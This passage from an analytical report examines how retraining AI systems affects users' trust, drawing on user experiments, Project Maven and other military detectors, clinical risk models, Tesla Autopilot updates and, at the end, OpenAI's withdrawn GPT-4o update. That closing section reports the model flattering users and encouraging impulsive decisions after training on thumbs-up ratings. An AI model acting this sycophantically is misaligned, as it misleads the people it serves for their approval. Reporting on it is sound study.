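Many systems show an explanation with each answer, such as the facts that counted most towards it. Retraining can change the explanations even where the answers stay the same. *Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023) tested how this affects users by keeping a system's recommendations fixed and varying only the explanations. Online workers made a series of decisions before and after an update. They all saw the same explanations before the update. Afterwards, some groups saw explanations that closely resembled the old ones, while others saw explanations that hardly resembled them at all.

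In one experiment, participants judged whether a mushroom was poisonous, which few people know how to do. In the other, participants judged whether a borrower would default on a loan, a subject most people have some ideas about. The researchers ran the loan experiment in two versions. In one, the early explanations conflicted with common beliefs about lending and the later ones could move closer to them. In the other, the early explanations fit those beliefs and the later ones could move away from them.

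Participants noticed the changed explanations in both the mushroom and loan tasks, whereas people who saw the Civil War portraits could not tell one model from the other. The task probably accounts for the difference. Wang and Yin note that their simplified updates produced explicit changes in the explanations. In the portrait task, the list of faces looks different for every portrait, even without an update. People may therefore notice an update more easily when it changes a part of the output that normally stays constant than when it changes a part that always varies. Developers cannot count on users noticing an update from the system's answers.

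Wang and Yin found no reliable evidence that the new explanations changed how often people followed the recommendations. In the loan task, however, participants reported more trust and satisfaction when the explanations moved closer to their own beliefs, and less when they moved away. The explanations had this effect partly by changing participants' impression of the system's accuracy, although nothing in the recommendations justified the change. An update could therefore make a system's reasons sound more plausible while making its answers worse. If a commander then asked the operators for their opinion, they might say the new version was an improvement.

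Pareek's groups differed in how much trust they reported after the messages, but reported trust can change without a change in reliance, as it did in the loan task. An announcement that raises a trust rating by 0.7 points may therefore have a smaller effect on what people accept, or none.

### Judging whether an update is an improvement

A person who knows about an update still has to decide whether to accept it. *Assessing Policy Updates* studied this decision with a computer game in which an agent, a program that chooses its own moves, crossed a grid to a goal. The agent gained points for blue and green balls and lost points for red balls, for stepping into lava and for each step it took. In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent and corrected moves they disagreed with. The system then offered a new version, which it chose from a small set of agents trained beforehand rather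 than retraining the agent on the spot. It chose the one that agreed most often with the corrections so far.

After some exclusions, 280 participants remained in four groups. A control group read that the agent had changed and received the new version automatically. The other three groups watched the old and new versions play side by side and could refuse the new one. One group watched them on the board where the participant had just made corrections, another on a board chosen at random, and the last on the board where the two versions' scores differed most, a method the researchers call "salient contrast". The researchers also warned participants that an update could make the agent worse.

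In the control group, 74% of updates improved the agent's score on the board the participant had corrected, but only 65% improved its average over a fixed set of 18 boards. Participants who saw the corrected board were best at judging whether the new version did better on it. But when an update had lowered the average over the 18 boards, they made the right choice in only 42.0% of cases, compared with 72.7% for participants who saw the contrast board.

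*Assessing Policy Updates* attributes the low figure to a tendency to assume that feedback always helps. In support, it cites a 2020 conference paper by Zhang and colleagues, which reportedly found that users kept their trust in a system after an update made it worse. The computer science bibliography dblp does not include this paper in its list of the conference's papers, *25th IUI 2020* (2020), and the cited page numbers belong to articles about drowsy drivers, charts and office assistants. Until someone finds the paper, the claim needs other evidence.

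The experiment offers some evidence that people put special faith in updates, but there is another possible explanation. On the corrected board, 74% of updates helped, while 65% helped on average across all boards. So at least 9 in every 100 updates helped on the corrected board without helping on average, which is at least a quarter of the 35 in 100 that failed to help on average. In these cases, participants who accepted the new version had just watched it do better. Their mistake was to judge all the boards by one, which anyone might do without special faith in updates. The situation is similar when a developer adds snowy images to the training data and then shows the commander how well the new detector works in snow.

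The contrast board has drawbacks. Suppose a new version scores one point more than the old on 17 boards and five points less on the other. It is 12 points better in total, yet the demonstration would show only the board where it did worse. An operator who works on that board needs to see this, but it could mislead a commander who must choose one version for all 18. Choosing the most informative board also requires both versions' scores on a range of boards. A developer with those scores could report them in a short table. None of the four groups received such a table, so it is unclear how much a demonstration adds to one.

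The demonstrations led to better agents. By the end, participants' agents scored 9.77 on average over the 18 boards with the contrast method, 9.02 with a random board and 8.11 in the control group. Only part of the advantage over the control group comes from what people saw, because people in that group could not refuse an update. A fairer comparison is between the two groups that could refuse, where agents scored 0.75 points higher with the contrast method than with a random board.

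After the five rounds, participants chose whether they or the agent would play the next game, with a bonus that depended on the score. The contrast group was the only one in which people who let the agent play had better agents than people who played themselves. This comparison comes closer to measuring justified trust than a rating does, because it relates people's reliance on the agent to what the agent could do. More people in the contrast group also let the agent play, but that difference was statistically significant only when compared with the random-board group.

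Participants' opinions would not have identified the best method. They were about equally satisfied with all three kinds of demonstration. When asked whether a demonstration had helped them see what their corrections changed, they gave the highest ratings to the one that replayed the corrected board, but people who saw the contrast board were much better at recognising a harmful update. An organisation that chooses how to present updates by asking users what they like could easily choose the replay.

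### Taking part in the retraining

The players in the grid game had helped to shape each update, which may itself affect trust. *Assessing Policy Updates* predicts that people who help to shape an update will be too optimistic. Wang and Yin cite a study by Smith-Renner and colleagues that is consistent with this, in which novices expected a model to correct its errors and improve on its own. But *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020) reports that asking people for feedback made them trust a model less and think it less accurate.

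These findings are compatible if they concern different judgments. Someone who has to correct a system looks closely at its mistakes and may come to think poorly of it but still expect the next version to be better. The ratings in the grid game fit this account. Even after five rounds of corrections, participants on average rated the agent as a worse player than themselves, at 3.64 in the contrast group and 3.09 in the control group on a scale where 4 meant equally good. The game was designed to be easy for humans, which would also keep the ratings low.

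An armed force that asks its operators to label errors for the next training set should therefore prepare for both effects. They may rely too little on the present version because they spent their time on its failures, and then accept the next version too readily because they helped make it. Testing this would require following the same people through several updates and recording which right and wrong answers they accept, as well as what they think of the system.

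### How much the feedback matters

The experiments differ most on whether an update disrupts people's work at all. An incompatible update clearly disrupted work in the assembly-line game. In the portrait experiment, people switched between two very different models without noticing and did somewhat better with the newer one. They got no feedback on the portraits, so they never learned enough about either model to form expectations that a change could violate. Participants in the assembly-line game had formed such expectations over 75 rounds, because each round brought a gain or a loss.

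Feedback thus makes users vulnerable to an incompatible update, but it also allows them to recover. The worst case would be an operator who learned the old version's limits in training, where an instructor supplied the right answers, and then received an update in the field, where nobody does. Like the assembly-line workers, she would have habits suited to the old version, and like the people searching through portraits, she would get no feedback. Jones and colleagues' students could not tell a reliable assistant from an unreliable one without feedback, which suggests that she would find it hard to discover the change from the system's answers alone.

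## Reports from retrained military systems

Military analysts have worked with retrained detectors in the field since late 2017. Public information about their experience comes mostly from interviews with officials, company announcements and a few well-connected journalists. These accounts have no control groups and rarely include complete counts, but they cover conditions missing from online games, such as a system that is moved to another continent and users who can switch it off.

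### Project Maven's first deployment

The US Department of Defense started Project Maven in April 2017 to find objects in drone video, because analysts could not keep up with the footage. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, described its plans that November in OTH's *Interview with Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan Part 1* (2018). Four small companies had each trained a detector on the same labelled video, but the detectors differed and only some suited the task. Shanahan expected such algorithms to be obsolete or less useful after six months.

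The first detector went to special operations analysts who watched video from the ScanEagle, a small drone. Its developers had trained it on thousands of hours of archived video from the Middle East. Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) also places the deployment there, but Shanahan had told OTH that the first units were in Africa, and later accounts name Somalia. The new area had more scrub, fewer buildings, and animals that did not appear in some of the training video. A few days into the trial, the system identified people, cars and types of building correctly about 60% of the time. The team refined it six times in about eight days, and accuracy rose to about 80%.

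Lieutenant Colonel Garry Floyd, the project's deputy chief, explained the procedure at a conference in May 2018, according to the defence news site C4ISRNET. He said developers retrained the model six times in five days in Africa Command, so the two officers agree on the number of updates but not on the period. If the detector labelled a palm tree as a person, an analyst could press a button marked "train AI", and the software saved the video frames before and after that moment. Staff outside the theatre relabelled the frames, the developers retrained the model, and the new version went back to the field, sometimes in a day or less.

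The button works only for errors that somebody notices, and an analyst can notice that the system has missed a person only by watching the video herself. The analysts probably kept watching at first. Shanahan predicted a couple of months in which they would keep staring at the screen while the algorithm did the same job, and called this "the worst of both worlds". The duplication was wasteful, but it let analysts compare the system's boxes with what they saw. The project aimed to free them from watching, and once they stop, nobody reports missed objects for relabelling.

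Six retrainings in five days also left each version in use for less than a day. If the rise from 60% to 80% came in equal steps, each update added about 3.3 points. An analyst would have to check about 1,500 objects with each version before that step reached twice its standard error. She could see the whole rise by checking a hundred objects at the start and a hundred at the end, so she might well have noticed that the detector had improved. Learning which kinds of object each version got wrong would have been much harder.

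Users could also move a slider to set how confident the detector had to be before it showed them a detection. Floyd explained that some might want only detections at 80% or above, while others might go down to 20% to catch things a person would normally miss. How often the detections shown at a given setting are right depends on the model's calibration. In the invented example of 400 boxes on familiar ground and 400 on new ground, an 80% threshold leaves 300 boxes in each place, and 90% of them are right on familiar ground but 58% on new ground. Retraining can also change the calibration, so a user who found a good setting for one version might need a different one for the next.

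Floyd also wanted operators to choose among algorithms tailored to different regions. That could reduce the effects of distribution shift, but an operator who works in several regions would have to learn several sets of limits.

### What the first users did

The journalist Katrina Manson reports in *Project Maven* (2026), a book that draws on hundreds of interviews, that the first users disconnected the system. Neither officer's published account mentions this. According to Kraus's (2026) review of the book, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, the special operators in Somalia found the software useless at first and began to use it only later, with help from a contractor.

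In the interview *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson describes how the detector's boxes flickered on and off because it judged each frame of video separately. At 30 frames a second, a detector that finds a person in 80% of frames misses that person in six frames every second. Lowering the confidence threshold would fill some of these gaps but add false boxes, and the analysts already complained that the system picked up everything.

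The project then sent a specialist in drone video to work alongside the analysts, encourage them to try the algorithms again and help adjust how they used them. They had to decide, for instance, whether to mark a detection with an outlined box or a solid blob, which might hide a weapon on someone's shoulder. Opinions began to change when, during a live operation, the detector found a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

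Retraining was therefore only one of several changes, and these accounts don't show how much it contributed to the users' return. One memorable success may also have raised trust more than it should have. Kraus reports that more than half of Maven's detections were still wrong after that success.

This may be consistent with the official figure of 80%, though it seems to contradict it. Suppose a video shows 100 people and vehicles. The detector identifies 80 of them correctly and draws another 100 boxes around bushes and shadows. It has identified 80% of the objects, yet 100 of its 180 boxes, or 56%, are wrong. An official who wants to show progress will naturally prefer the first percentage, but the second better reflects the work of an analyst who has to examine every box. The published accounts do not define their measures, and the figures may also come from different months or sites.

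Disconnecting a detector whose boxes are mostly wrong can be justified, and the analysts had seen the errors on their own screens. But it also stops the corrections that retraining depends on, so the developers must find labels elsewhere to win the users back.

### The Air Force test of 2021

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, an Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program, which Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program had performed well in ideal conditions, in which one sensor viewed a lone surface-to-surface missile at a slant. The testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson recalled that it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but its own confidence put the figure at 90%. The analysts in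 Somalia could check a box against the video, but a user who had only this program's confidence to go by would have fared much worse.

If its average confidence was 90%, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 65 points. A user who trusted that figure would have expected 10 errors in 100 answers and got 75. A slider like Maven's would have given little protection, because a typical wrong answer would have passed a threshold of 80%.

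The Air Force changed the sensor and the number of missiles as well as the angle, and Simpson did not separate the effects. Later accounts often attribute the failure to the angle alone. This is plausible, because accuracy in Shaya's radar experiments fell steeply as the test angle moved away from the training angles. But the other changes may also have contributed, so adding overhead pictures of single missiles to the training data might fix only part of the problem.

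Simpson blamed the people who had "fed it the wrong training data". Better data would probably have raised accuracy at the new angle, but the program might still have been just as confident when shown another unfamiliar view. Such data is also hard to collect. According to the Defense One article, armed forces have plenty of overhead imagery but much less from other viewpoints, and pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are harder to get than pictures of pedestrians. Researchers increasingly generate artificial images to fill the gap.

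Simpson's remarks are valuable because an official rarely has a reason to exaggerate a failure of his own service's technology. But he did not say how many images the testers used, how accurate the program had been before the change, or whether anyone then retrained it. In 2026, Air Force Times overstated the result by describing the 25% as a score "in real conditions", although Simpson had described a test of an experimental program.

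### The Maven Smart System in exercises

Project Maven's detectors later became part of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines data from many sensors, highlights possible targets and sends strike requests up the chain of command. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) studied how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which begin with simulations and end with units firing live rounds at practice targets. The developers followed a 90-day cycle of development, testing, feedback and production, timed to the exercises.

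This gives users up to three months with each version, compared with six retrainings in five days. They can also regularly try a new version in an exercise, where a mistaken identification does not endanger people near a real target. The organisers know where the practice targets are, so they can tell soldiers which identifications were wrong. Operators in the field often lack this kind of feedback.

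Soldiers told Probasco that they had noticed the algorithm getting worse as the weather shifted. It still worked, but they consulted the developers, who quickly improved it across different weather conditions. The people searching Civil War portraits, however, could not tell when a very different model had replaced the one they were using. The soldiers had probably used their system for longer, and weather is easy to see, so a change in it is a convenient cue to check more carefully. The soldiers' account is one anecdote without a measurement, and soldiers who failed to notice a decline could not have reported it.

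An update to this system could also replace one company's algorithm with another's. At least 21 software and AI companies took part, and the contractor ECS Federal added and dropped developers as the programme's needs changed. What soldiers had learned about how one company's detector performed in rain might not apply to its replacement.

General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps during early development, judged the project's progress by targeting efficiency. Probasco reports that a cell of about 20 people matched the performance of an Iraq war cell backed by more than 2,000 staff. Army leaders hope that units will eventually make a thousand good targeting decisions in an hour. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

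A team can work faster because its software is better or because its members check less, and measuring speed does not show which. According to GZERO Media (2026), adding large language models raised the number of targets the system could process in a day from about 1,000 to 5,000, and Manson warns that the ability to verify them is eroding. Kraus quotes an officer who described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." To judge whether those acceptances were justified, an evaluator would need to know how many of the accepted answers and how many of the rejected ones were right, as in the experiments on confidence and explanations.

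### The published accuracy figures

The most quoted accuracy figures for Maven are about 60% for the system, less than 30% for the system in bad weather or poor visibility, and 84% for human analysts. Air Force Times published them in 2026, crediting Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report. That report is probably the magazine article that the Bloomberg journalist Manson mentions to Hendrix. Manson wrote the article after the 18th Airborne Corps showed her an unclassified demonstration of the system.

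The date is important for a system that changes so often. Air Force Times writes that Maven "can" identify objects at this rate, but if the 90-day cycle continued, between five and nine new versions could have appeared between the two articles. A commander who used the 2024 figures in 2026 would be judging a model that might no longer exist. The later figures do not settle how much has changed. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, gives one for Ukraine in a different unit altogether:

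| Period | Published figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| First days of the 2017 deployment | About 60% of identifications correct | Government Executive |
| Just over a week into that deployment | About 80% correct | Government Executive |
| Early use in Somalia | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| Published in 2024 | About 60% correct overall, under 30% in bad conditions | Air Force Times |
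| Ukraine, "long after" Maven's deployment there | Ten incorrect detections per square kilometre | *Point, click, destroy* |

The 60% in this table is not comparable with the earlier 80%, because the later system processed data from different sensors and looked for different objects in different places. The rate per square kilometre is not comparable with a percentage, because the share of detections that are false also depends on how many real targets an area contains. In an area of 100 square kilometres, that rate produces 1,000 false detections. If the area held 50 real vehicles and the system found every one, about 95% of its detections would be wrong. The same false-alarm rate would matter far less in a dense concentration of armour.

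The analysts' 84% against the system's 60% would be a reason to prefer analysts if they could examine every image, but the system also searches imagery that nobody has time to look at. For that imagery, the alternative to a 60% detector may be no search at all. The figures also do not show how often analysts and the system fail on the same images, which determines how well they would do together.

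The drop below 30% is the most useful of these numbers for a user, because she can recognise bad weather and poor visibility herself. An operator who knew only the overall 60% would rely on the system too much in fog and too little on a clear day.

### Overnight retraining for Ukraine

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the 18th Airborne Corps sent people to Europe to help find Russian forces with Maven. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson explains that the algorithms were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. The Americans gathered more satellite images and asked companies including Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business for better algorithms. They retrained the system overnight on images of the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv, and it started to find things.

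Kraus reports that by May the corps was frequently passing "points of interest" to the Ukrainians, with 70 on some days and a record of 267 in one day. Soldiers had therefore come to use the system heavily, but these counts don't measure how many of its suggestions people discarded first or how many of those they passed on were wrong.

The choice of training images may also have limited what the new version could do. An image of a tank column gives developers many examples at once but does little to train a detector to find a single tank under trees. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs a Ukrainian drone company, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets at the front because they are camouflaged. He was talking about automatic targeting in general and did not describe any retraining, but camouflaged targets are the kind that a retrained detector can miss without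 anyone noticing.

Developers later adapted Maven's algorithms to recognise Chinese ships from small drone boats. Manson told Hendrix that ocean spray on the lens could interrupt the tracking of a vessel. Officials argued to her that they could accept more errors at sea than in a city, because a missed shot at sea would hit water rather than civilians. A commander can sensibly set limits this way, provided that someone has checked that the area is empty of civilian boats. The decision then depends on the harm an error would do as well as the error rate, and retraining the model does not change that harm.

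A wrong target can result from outdated records as well as from a model's error. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, a missile struck an elementary school in Minab and killed at least 168 people. Members of Congress asked whether Maven had helped select the target. People briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that the coordinates came from outdated intelligence that did not show the school, and former officials blamed people rather than AI, according to Air Force Times. The Pentagon had given no official explanation when that article appeared. If the preliminary account is right, the error was in the records that people gave to the system, and retraining a detector would not have removed it.

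### Retraining an F-35 between flights

F-35 pilots depend on software to identify radars and radios from their signals, usually far beyond the range of the human eye. An enemy can make a known radar hard to recognise by operating it in a new mode. Trevithick (2026), in *AI Is Now Helping The F-35 Spot Enemy Air Defenses*, describes a case from patrols near Ukraine. The pilots knew from intelligence that a Russian-made SA-20 air-defence system was there, but the aircraft did not identify it. Ground staff updated the data and loaded it back into the jet.

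In February 2026, Lockheed Martin, which makes the aircraft, announced that it had tested a machine learning model for this task in flight at a base in Nevada (Lockheed Martin, 2026). The model distinguished between emitters (sources of radio signals) whose identity had been ambiguous. Afterwards, engineers labelled new emitters with an automated tool, retrained the model within minutes to recognise the new class, and loaded it for the next flight.

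Reprogramming "within minutes" may save less time than it seems to. According to Breaking Defense's *Lockheed test-flies F-35 with artificial intelligence to quickly ID unknown contacts*, the Air Force's existing process for updating threat data can take months for older aircraft, but only hours for a growing number of others. Lockheed's figure covers the reprogramming, but as Trevithick notes, outsiders don't know how long the engineers needed to obtain the data and get the new model back to the aircraft.

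Labelling may be the harder step. Engineers at a test range can presumably check which emitters were on. In a war, someone has to decide whether an unfamiliar signal comes from a new weapon or an old one in a new mode. The SA-20 was an easy case because intelligence had already identified it by other means. A model trained on a wrong label would confidently repeat the mistake on every aircraft that received the update.

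Lockheed Martin did not publish error rates for the new class or for emitters the model could already identify. The missing rates for the familiar emitters matter more to a pilot who has flown with the earlier version. When Ricci and colleagues added new classes to an image classifier, it made more errors on the old ones. That result may not apply to radar signals, and Lockheed's engineers may have prevented such losses by replaying old examples. But a new class that closely resembles a known radar would probably cause new mistakes, and Lockheed did not say in its announcement whether anyone ran a regression test before the next flight.

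The test did include a useful safeguard. A company spokesperson told Trevithick that the pilot saw identifications from both the existing system and the new one. When the two disagree, the pilot can tell that at least one is wrong, even if nobody knows the right answer. Suppose that an emitter can be only one of two types, that the existing system is right 90% of the time and the new one 95%, and that their errors are independent. They will disagree on 14% of emitters, and the new system will be right in 68% of those cases. When they agree, they will be right more than 99% of the time. In reality, both depend on the aircraft's sensors and may make the same mistakes, so agreement would be less reassuring than in this example.

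However, the display compared the AI model with the older identification system, not with the model's previous version. If retraining made the model worse on a familiar radar, the pilot might see a new disagreement but could not tell that the update had caused it. The company could have reported how often the two systems disagreed and which was right, before and after retraining, but it has so far published none of this.

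Lockheed confirmed to Breaking Defense that it paid for the work itself rather than doing it under an Air Force contract, and it has an interest in selling the result. The announcement is good evidence that engineers can retrain and reload such a model between flights, but it contains no data on whether a pilot should trust the reloaded model as much as the one before it.

### Army target recognition

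The US Army is adapting its aided target recognition software, which finds targets in drone imagery. The trade publication ExecutiveGov reports that the Army's C5ISR Center tested the software with an operational unit and used the soldiers' feedback to refine it for new missions. The developers train the models on images from a range of environments so that the software can find camouflaged targets in poor conditions. ExecutiveGov gives no accuracy figures and does not specify how much of the adaptation involved retraining.

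The Army plans a live flight test at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, with software that coordinates groups of drones. Yuma is in the desert, so a good result there would reveal little about performance in snow or woodland. The test could still provide a before-and-after comparison, which all these military accounts lack. If the Army recorded the flights and ran the versions from before and after the soldiers' feedback on the same video, it could count the targets that only the new version recognized and those that only the old version did.

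## Reports from hospitals, cars and chat assistants

Hospitals record what happens to each patient, so researchers can check a model's predictions years after it made them. Carmakers and chat companies publish less, but regulators and public complaints have revealed some details. These civilian sources include counts from before and after a change, which the military accounts mostly lack.

### Clinical models that nobody changes

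EuroSCORE is a formula that estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes its performance on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start of that period, the average predicted risk was 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, the average predicted risk was 7.6%, but only 2.8% died.

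Suppose a surgeon had noticed early on that the actual risk was about 73% of the stated one, and kept correcting for it. By the end, her correction would have been wrong even though the formula had not changed. She would have lowered the formula's 7.6% to 5.6%, which was twice the actual death rate.

A model can still rank patients well after its probabilities have become inaccurate. Van Calster and colleagues also describe models that predicted kidney injury, trained on admissions from 2003 to hospitals of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). Until 2012, the models ranked a patient who developed the injury above one who did not about 75% of the time. But the injury rate fell from 7.7% to 6.2% of admissions, and the models increasingly overestimated the risk. A doctor could still have used them to decide whom to see first, but not to decide whether a patient's risk was above a fixed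 level.

### What updating did to a ten-year series

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) used a longer VA series in *Emerging algorithmic bias* to compare models left alone with models kept up to date. They trained three models on operations from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, and tested them every quarter until 2023 on about 1.57 million further operations. They left one copy of each model unchanged. A monitoring program tracked the other copy's calibration and triggered an adjustment whenever it got worse. This happened twice for the death model, four times for the pneumonia model and six times for the readmission model.

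All three unchanged models became less accurate and less well calibrated. The adjustments kept the models of death and pneumonia calibrated but did not restore their accuracy. The adjusted readmission model regained accuracy and calibration, but it correctly flagged a smaller share of readmitted patients than its 69% in 2013, while the unchanged copy flagged a growing share.

A likely reason is the cutoff, which Davis and colleagues set at a predicted risk of 8.8% on the 2013 data. Readmissions fell from 9.3% of cases to 7.3%, so an adjustment would generally lower the predictions. A patient whose predicted risk falls from 10% to 8% comes off the high-risk list, although her health and her rank have not changed. A doctor told only that the update had restored the model's accuracy would not expect the model to miss more readmissions.

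The pneumonia model's accuracy also fell further for Black patients than for White patients, which the overall figures did not show. The adjustments improved accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap. Davis and colleagues worked from past records, and no doctor used these versions, so their work does not show how staff would have coped with six adjustments in ten years.

Few hospitals seem to have faced that problem. Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, reviewed 56 models in clinical use and found that developers had updated only seven since their introduction. The true number is probably higher, because researchers often publish soon after a model goes into use, before any later updates. US regulators can approve some planned changes to medical software in advance, which may make updates more common.

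More frequent retraining had a modest benefit in at least one simulation. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (2026) reports an expected calibration error of 3.1 points with weekly retraining and 5.2 points with none. A hospital would have to weigh that improvement of about two points against asking its staff to learn 52 versions of the model a year.

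### A sepsis alert in the pandemic

Conditions can also change within weeks. Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, supplies hospitals with a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model can alert staff when the score passes a threshold. The University of Michigan's hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived, because nurses reported that there were too many.

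Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case, the hospitals had 10,159 patients on an average day, and the model raised alerts for 953 of them, or 9%. Three weeks after the first case, there were 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts, or 21%.

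Some of this rise is not evidence of a problem with the model, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker. If none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts would have come from 14% of those who remained. The absence of those patients does not explain the other 410 alerts a day. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, call the alerts spurious and argue that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. One of them chaired the committee that switched the model off.

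Their explanation is plausible, but Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure how many alerts were correct, and many COVID-19 patients were gravely ill. The hospital may still have had good reason to pause the alerts, because even correct ones help little when nurses have no time to respond.

The nurses noticed the change because it gave them more work. If the pandemic had led the model to overlook septic patients instead, the nurses would have received fewer alerts and might not have complained. Finlayson and colleagues therefore want hospital committees to both monitor accuracy and make it easy for staff to report problems. They also warn that a routine update to the record-keeping software can alter the definition of a measurement that a model uses, which changes the model's predictions even though nobody has updated the model.

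### A new version of the sepsis model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. The first version used the same fixed weights everywhere, whereas hospitals train the second on their own patients, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, and it did better than the first in all four. It ranked a septic patient above a non-septic one 82% to 92% of the time, depending on the health system, compared with 65% to 84% for the first version.

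To compare the systems, they looked for the score at which the new version would catch 60% of septic patients in each.

| Health system | Score that catches 60% of septic patients | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 20% |

If hospitals set their limits this way, a score of 20 would be a warning at Michigan but not at Emory. A doctor who moved between them would have to relearn what the scores mean, although the product has the same name and version number. Staff who stayed at one hospital would also have to relearn them, since Wong, Cao and colleagues had counted any score of 6 or more from the first version as an alert.

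The hospitals did little to prepare staff for this, as far as the published account shows. Wong, Currey and colleagues report that the only change to the clinical routine was which version triggered the alerts, and they mention no notice or training. The hospitals could have warned staff in one sentence that, during a patient's first hour, the new version's predictions are unreliable until a blood count is available. This limit is important because at Michigan, 30% of septic patients met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and had no blood count.

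The old version kept running in the background, with its scores hidden from staff, so the researchers could compare both versions on the same patients. They published overall measures but no count of negative flips. At Michigan, either version would catch 807 of the study's 1,345 septic patients if set to catch 60%. The new version could therefore miss anywhere from none to 538 of the patients the old one caught. The hospital has the data to find the actual number and to check whether those patients share anything a nurse could recognise.

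### Driver assistance that changes overnight

Carmakers can update a car's software over the air, and the car may steer or warn differently the next morning. There is little direct evidence of how owners cope. In 2017, a human-factors researcher published a record of six months with her own Tesla Model S. She was sometimes confused about which mode the car was in, and it switched modes unexpectedly, but her trust in it rose over time. That could be due to practice, improved software or the absence of an accident, and one driver's record is not enough to separate these explanations.

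In a later survey, most Tesla drivers checked several sources of information when their software changed, usually online rather than in the owner's manual. Their own impressions of an update may mislead them. Engineers who tested the Tesla Model 3 found that its vision system performed very inconsistently, even in a single car, so a driver who noticed a late warning after an update could easily blame the new version for ordinary variation.

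Crash counts avoid this problem but have others. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), calculated in 2017 that airbag deployments in Teslas fell by 40% after the cars received Autosteer, an automatic steering feature. Some cars came with Autosteer and others received it in an over-the-air update. *New Analysis Challenges Bold Tesla Claims*, by the vehicle-safety campaign firm Safety Research & Strategies, disputes this finding. Any such calculation depends on knowing how far the cars drove before and after the change. It also cannot show whether drivers paid more or less attention.

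NHTSA later looked more directly at drivers' attention when it investigated Autopilot, which combines Autosteer with cruise control. The agency concluded in its *EA22002 Close Resume* that the controls and warnings were insufficient in some circumstances for a system that needs constant supervision. In December 2023, Tesla recalled all its models with Autopilot and sent out a five-part software remedy. Among other changes, the remedy made some alerts larger, monitored drivers more closely just after they switched Autopilot on, and suspended the feature for a week after repeated inattention. It mainly changed how the car supervised drivers, so its success depended on whether they behaved differently.

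Less than five months later, NHTSA had doubts about the remedy. Its letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), lists 20 crashes of cars that already had it. In five of them, the driver had accidentally overridden the steering, which cancelled Autosteer but left cruise control on. The remedy included a setting for this problem. With the setting on, an accidental override switches off both functions, and the car slows noticeably to alert the driver.

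But the setting was off by default in cars that received the remedy over the air. Owners had to find it in a menu, and NHTSA's testers could change it while driving. The agency did not say whether the setting was on in any of the five cars. Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of automated vehicles, told Fortune (2024) that he doubted Tesla had much analysis showing that the fixes would improve safety.

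In a preliminary test of cars with the cabin camera covered, NHTSA also found that the remedy made no difference to when the warnings started. The remedy may have had more effect in cars whose camera could see the driver, which the test did not include.

The 20 crashes do not prove that the remedy failed, because the letter does not include the distance driven. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the remedy, the number of warnings to put hands on the wheel, and the number of cars with the optional setting on. Even these figures would need careful interpretation, because the remedy's stricter monitoring might give more warnings to a driver who behaved exactly as before.

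Tesla also kept changing the software, adjusting the sensitivity of the new monitoring and releasing separate updates to reduce crashes on wet roads and in turn lanes. If crashes then became rarer, it would be hard to tell which change was responsible, or whether drivers were behaving differently at all. Whether the remedy altered their behaviour is therefore an open question in the letter.

### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

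Outsiders had to infer from test questions how ChatGPT changed in 2023. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI itself explained what went wrong with an April 2025 update. The update caused GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, to flatter users, confirm their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. Researchers call such excessive agreement sycophancy.

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to favor answers that agree with them.

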